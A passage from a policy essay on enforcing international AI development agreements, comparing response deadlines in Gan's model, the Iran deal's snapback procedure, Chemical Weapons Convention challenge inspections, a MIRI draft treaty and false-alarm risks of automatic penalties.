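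Gan's dates matter only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example because a country can use it before either side reaches the final level of capability. This further assumption may exaggerate the danger of the follower's cheating. In the simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes a leader that waits out the full 36 months. But once ahead, the follower has nobody to copy, and the leader still reaches the final level first, at month 39.6.

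Gan's finding that the response window shrinks is more dependable than any of the dates, since it holds in every variation of the model that gives the countries some time to respond at the start. The window shrinks because computing power grows. If computing power doubled every three months instead of six, cooperation would end at month 10.9. An agreement that also stopped both countries from adding chips would remove the cause of the shrinking.

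The capability level at which development stops also matters. *AI breakout time* argues for a level low enough that others could catch a violator well before it reached dangerous capabilities. Progress speeds up as AI improves, so a pause at a higher level leaves less time. Gan's pause begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering, while Plan A's begins later, when AI matches top human experts.

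## Deadlines and responses agreed in advance

In Gan's model, taking two months to respond ends cooperation eight months sooner. Governments might respond faster by agreeing on a response before anyone cheats. Arms control negotiators have done this by setting time limits for particular steps and by making a step happen automatically unless enough states vote to stop it. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran used both methods.

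### How snapback worked

Under the deal, the Security Council lifted the sanctions it had imposed on Iran since 2006. If Iran then broke the deal, restoring them in the usual way would have required a new resolution, which Russia or China could have vetoed. Resolution 2231, reproduced in the United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015), avoided this by letting permanent members veto continued sanctions relief but not the return of sanctions.

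Any country in the Iran nuclear deal could notify the UN Security Council of what it believed was "significant non-performance" by another. The Council then had 30 days to vote on a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. If no member proposed one within 10 days, the Council's president had to. Unless the Council adopted it, all six earlier resolutions on Iran came back into force after the 30 days. Permanent members could therefore use their veto to bring the sanctions back, but not to block their return.

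The deal also had a dispute procedure that gave a joint commission up to 35 days to settle a complaint. Security Council Report's *Iran* (2025) describes this as the first stage of snapback and the Council's 30 days as the second, so the whole process could take about two months. The power to use snapback would expire on 18 October 2025, when the Council was due to stop considering Iran's nuclear programme.

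### Thirty days after six years

| Event | Date | Months from first reported breach |
|---|---|---|
| The United States leaves the deal | May 2018 | −14 |
| The IAEA first reports Iranian breaches (detection) | July 2019 | 0 |
| Britain, France and Germany open the dispute procedure | January 2020 | 6 |
| The United States tries to trigger snapback | August 2020 | 13 |
| Iran rejects a second proposed settlement | August 2022 | 37 |
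| Britain, France and Germany trigger snapback | 28 August 2025 | 73 |
| UN sanctions return (first costly response by the Council) | 27 September 2025 | 74 |

Once the three European governments acted, the procedure ran on schedule. South Korea, which held the Council's presidency, proposed the required resolution, according to Mishra (2025), in *UN Security Council rejects bid to continue Iran sanctions relief*. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief* records the vote on 19 September as 4 in favour and 9 against, with 2 abstentions. The resolution needed nine votes in favour, so it failed without anyone using the reversed veto. A week later the Council rejected by the same margin a proposal to extend the deal, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan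 of Action*. The sanctions returned at 8 p.m. New York time on 27 September, according to a statement published by the German Federal Foreign Office. In 2006, by contrast, the Council took more than ten months after the Board's referral to agree on its first sanctions.

But those 30 days came at the end of a 74-month wait, as long as the Soviet Union took to promise to dismantle the Krasnoyarsk radar. In the meantime, Iran's stock of enriched uranium grew from 372 kilograms in November 2019 to 8,413 in May 2025, and its highest level of enrichment rose from 4.5 to 60 per cent, according to the European notification to the Council, *Lettre datée du 28 août 2025* (Beutin, Dharmadhikari and Woodward, 2025).

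The three governments waited partly because they hoped to save the deal. Iran had said in 2015 that it would treat the return of the old resolutions as grounds to stop keeping its commitments. Snapback would also have restored the same six resolutions whether Iran had slightly too much low-enriched uranium, as in 2019, or a stockpile close to weapons grade, as in 2025. Such a severe penalty is hard to use against a small breach, and Iran increased its breaches in steps.

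The dispute procedure did not force a decision either. The countries in the deal agreed they needed more time, and a stage meant to last 35 days was still unresolved more than five years later.

The approaching expiry date forced a decision. The three governments also wanted to finish before Russia took over the Council's presidency in October. They sent their notification 51 days before snapback expired, three weeks before the last day on which it could have worked. But the expiry date had given them no reason to act in 2020, and in the summer of 2025 they offered to postpone it if Iran let inspectors back in, accounted for its highly enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States.

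The 30-day deadline may have produced one concession. During those 30 days, Iran agreed in Cairo on a way to resume IAEA inspections, but it never carried out the agreement.

### Was the trigger valid?

Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, called the notification "null and void", according to Iran International's *E3 says Iran left no choice but to reimpose UN sanctions*. He argued that the three governments had broken their own commitments under the deal. The Russian Foreign Ministry sided with Iran in its *Foreign Ministry statement on the United Kingdom, Germany, and France’s unlawful actions* (2025) and added that the three had not completed the dispute procedure.

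Britain's representative answered that Resolution 2231 required only a notification from a country in the deal. The text supports Britain, because it only "encourages" the participants to use the deal's own procedures. It is less clear on whether a country that breaks the deal can lose its right to trigger snapback, and who would decide that. The United States faced a similar objection in August 2020, when most Council members dismissed its attempt because it had left the deal two years earlier, which Britain, France and Germany never did.

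The E3's *Letter dated 20 November 2025* (2025) also rejects Russia's claim that Resolution 2231 expired that October, arguing that snapback had cancelled the expiry clause three weeks before that date.

Snapback prevented a veto of the sanctions' return, but the later decisions needed to enforce them could still be blocked. The UN's staff notified all member states and put the sanctions lists back online. But *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (Massoud, 2026) reports that Russia and China were still resisting the committee's revival a year later. The Council also had to appoint its panel of experts by consensus. *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran* (Nichols, 2026) reports that it failed to do so for a year, until the two countries vetoed the panel's mandate. Snapback imposed a penalty quickly, but the response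 has not been effective, because the sanctions have not brought Iran back into compliance.

### Inspections that nobody requests

The Chemical Weapons Convention has an even tighter timetable. Any member can demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory, and the accused state has no right to refuse. As with snapback, the procedure goes ahead by default. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop an inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours because they consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention's scope.

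| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| The accused state learns which site inspectors want to see | At least 12 hours before they reach its point of entry |
| It starts recording the vehicles that leave the site | 12 hours after they arrive |
| It brings the inspectors to the site's perimeter | 36 hours after they arrive |
| It lets them inside | 108 hours after they arrive |
| The inspectors finish | 84 hours after starting, unless both sides agree to extend |

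If the accused state used all the time available, the inspectors would finish eight and a half days after it learned the location. It could spend five of those days hiding evidence before letting them in. The state's record of departing vehicles is meant to make that harder, as is the inspectors' watch on the exits once they reach the perimeter.

No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has ever requested a challenge inspection, even though Syria kept undeclared chemical weapons after joining. One likely reason is that an accuser needs to know which site to name. If inspectors found nothing, the accused state could claim it had been cleared and might demand an inspection of the accuser in return.

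In both agreements, the deadlines started only when one government chose to accuse another, so they could speed up the procedure but not the decision to begin it. Negotiators could remove this choice by starting the deadlines as soon as inspectors report a breach. In Iran's case, that would have brought the sanctions back in August 2019. It would also have ended the deal over a small excess of low-enriched uranium, a year after the United States had itself withdrawn.

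### Fast inspections and undated decisions in AI proposals

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a paper by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, contains a draft treaty that borrows from the Chemical Weapons Convention. An accused state would have to acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within 5 days, half the 10 days the convention allows. It would have to open a suspected site within 24 hours of the Executive Council calling for an inspection, while the convention allows 108 hours after inspectors arrive. Until it did, other states could watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it.

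But the Executive Council could order an inspection only by consensus, and its first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own sites. The draft omits the convention's most useful feature, which is that an inspection goes ahead unless a large majority objects. It also sets no deadline for the Executive Council to order an inspection, decide whether a violation has occurred or choose a penalty.

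Even a five-day deadline for an explanation could be too long. The draft would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, about a twentieth of what GPT-4 needed. At 400 trillion useful operations a second per chip, a hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s could complete such a run in about three days, before the state's explanation was due. The draft would therefore also ban unmonitored clusters of more than 16 H100s, a number that would need about five years for the same run. If other governments found a banned cluster, they could respond to that violation before training starts.

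The draft would let a member act alone in urgent cases. A member with "credible evidence" that someone was trying to build superintelligence in breach of the rules could sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize its chips or bomb it. The member would normally have to try sanctions and other measures first, but not in an emergency. The other members would promise in advance not to retaliate. Like Israel when it bombed Al Kibar, the member would not have to wait for an international vote, but its government would still have to decide to attack another country. The promise not to retaliate might also offer little protection if the target were the United States or China.

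The draft is stricter about declared data centres. If inspectors could not establish that the chips there were doing permitted work, the owner would have to switch them off without waiting for governments to resolve the dispute.

*How to Catch a GPU* compares eight proposals for AI agreements. Six include challenge inspections, and four include kill-switches, which disable chips. The survey treats a complete shutdown as a reliable last resort because an operator can cut the power to a whole data centre from one point. But the operator might be the violator, or answer to it. Like Baker and colleagues, the survey leaves the decision to enforce to others.

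Plan A tries to solve this problem by specifying where the chips are located. Under the deal, the United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, next to China, and China would build its own in Canada. If the deal collapsed, each country would destroy its chips as it left so that the other could not seize them, and both would fall back on smaller reserves agreed in advance. This would eliminate the chips whose build-up shortens the response window in Gan's model, without either country having to bomb the other's territory.

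A leader would still have to decide that the deal was over, perhaps on disputed evidence. The arrangement would also do little about chips hidden at home. It is better suited to an open breakdown, which members of the plan's team consider the larger danger. They put the chance that the deal breaks down or seriously weakens within ten years at about 50 per cent, and the chance that a hidden project overtakes it at about 20 per cent.

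### From 15 days to 35 seconds

AI developers face reporting deadlines under American state law. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will give them 72 hours. OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

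In the earlier example of a secret training run with 47 days left, the 15-day reporting deadline would use up almost a third of the time, and the 72-hour one about 6 per cent. But these laws apply to companies that know about an incident and are willing to report it, and a government training a forbidden model in secret would not report itself.

OpenAI's 35 seconds are counted from when someone gives the order, and they apply to the company's own computers. In the historical cases, carrying out a decision was seldom the slow part. Israel took six months to decide what to do about the Syrian reactor and one night to destroy it. A faster off switch would save time only if someone with the authority to use it had already decided to do so, or had agreed to let inspectors decide.

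### Punishing a false alarm

Automatic responses are risky because they leave less time to discover a mistake. Even an accurate test can produce more false alarms than correct ones, because most sites are innocent. Suppose inspectors check 1,000 data centres, one of which is breaking the agreement. Their test catches a violator 90 per cent of the time and wrongly flags an innocent site 1 per cent of the time. On average, they would get about ten false alarms and 0.9 correct ones, so about 11 in 12 automatic penalties would fall on innocent owners.

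Requiring a second test of the same quality would make about nine in ten of the remaining alarms real, if the tests made their mistakes independently. But it would also raise the violator's chance of escaping from 10 to 19 per cent. To be independent, the tests would need to use different evidence, since two teams studying the same satellite photographs might make the same mistake.

The two independent reviews of the evidence on the Syrian reactor each took about a week or less, so a second check need not take months. A week-long check would be quick enough for a three-month training run but not for a three-day one.

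The harm from a mistaken response also depends on whether anyone can reverse it. An owner who switches off a data centre for a week loses a week's work, so a temporary shutdown is a reasonable automatic response to unexplained activity, at least where inspectors already have access. Destroying the chips or bombing the building is much harder to justify on a first alarm. Under the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft, the Executive Council would review each attack and could penalise a member that had attacked without good reason, but this would not reverse the destruction or any deaths.

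Snapback had little protection against mistakes. A country in the deal only had to believe that Iran was seriously in breach, and no inspectors or court had to confirm it. Iran's breaches were real and well documented, so this did no harm in 2025. But lifting the sanctions would take a new resolution, which any permanent member could veto. If the accusation had been false, Iran might have had to persuade its accusers to admit their mistake.
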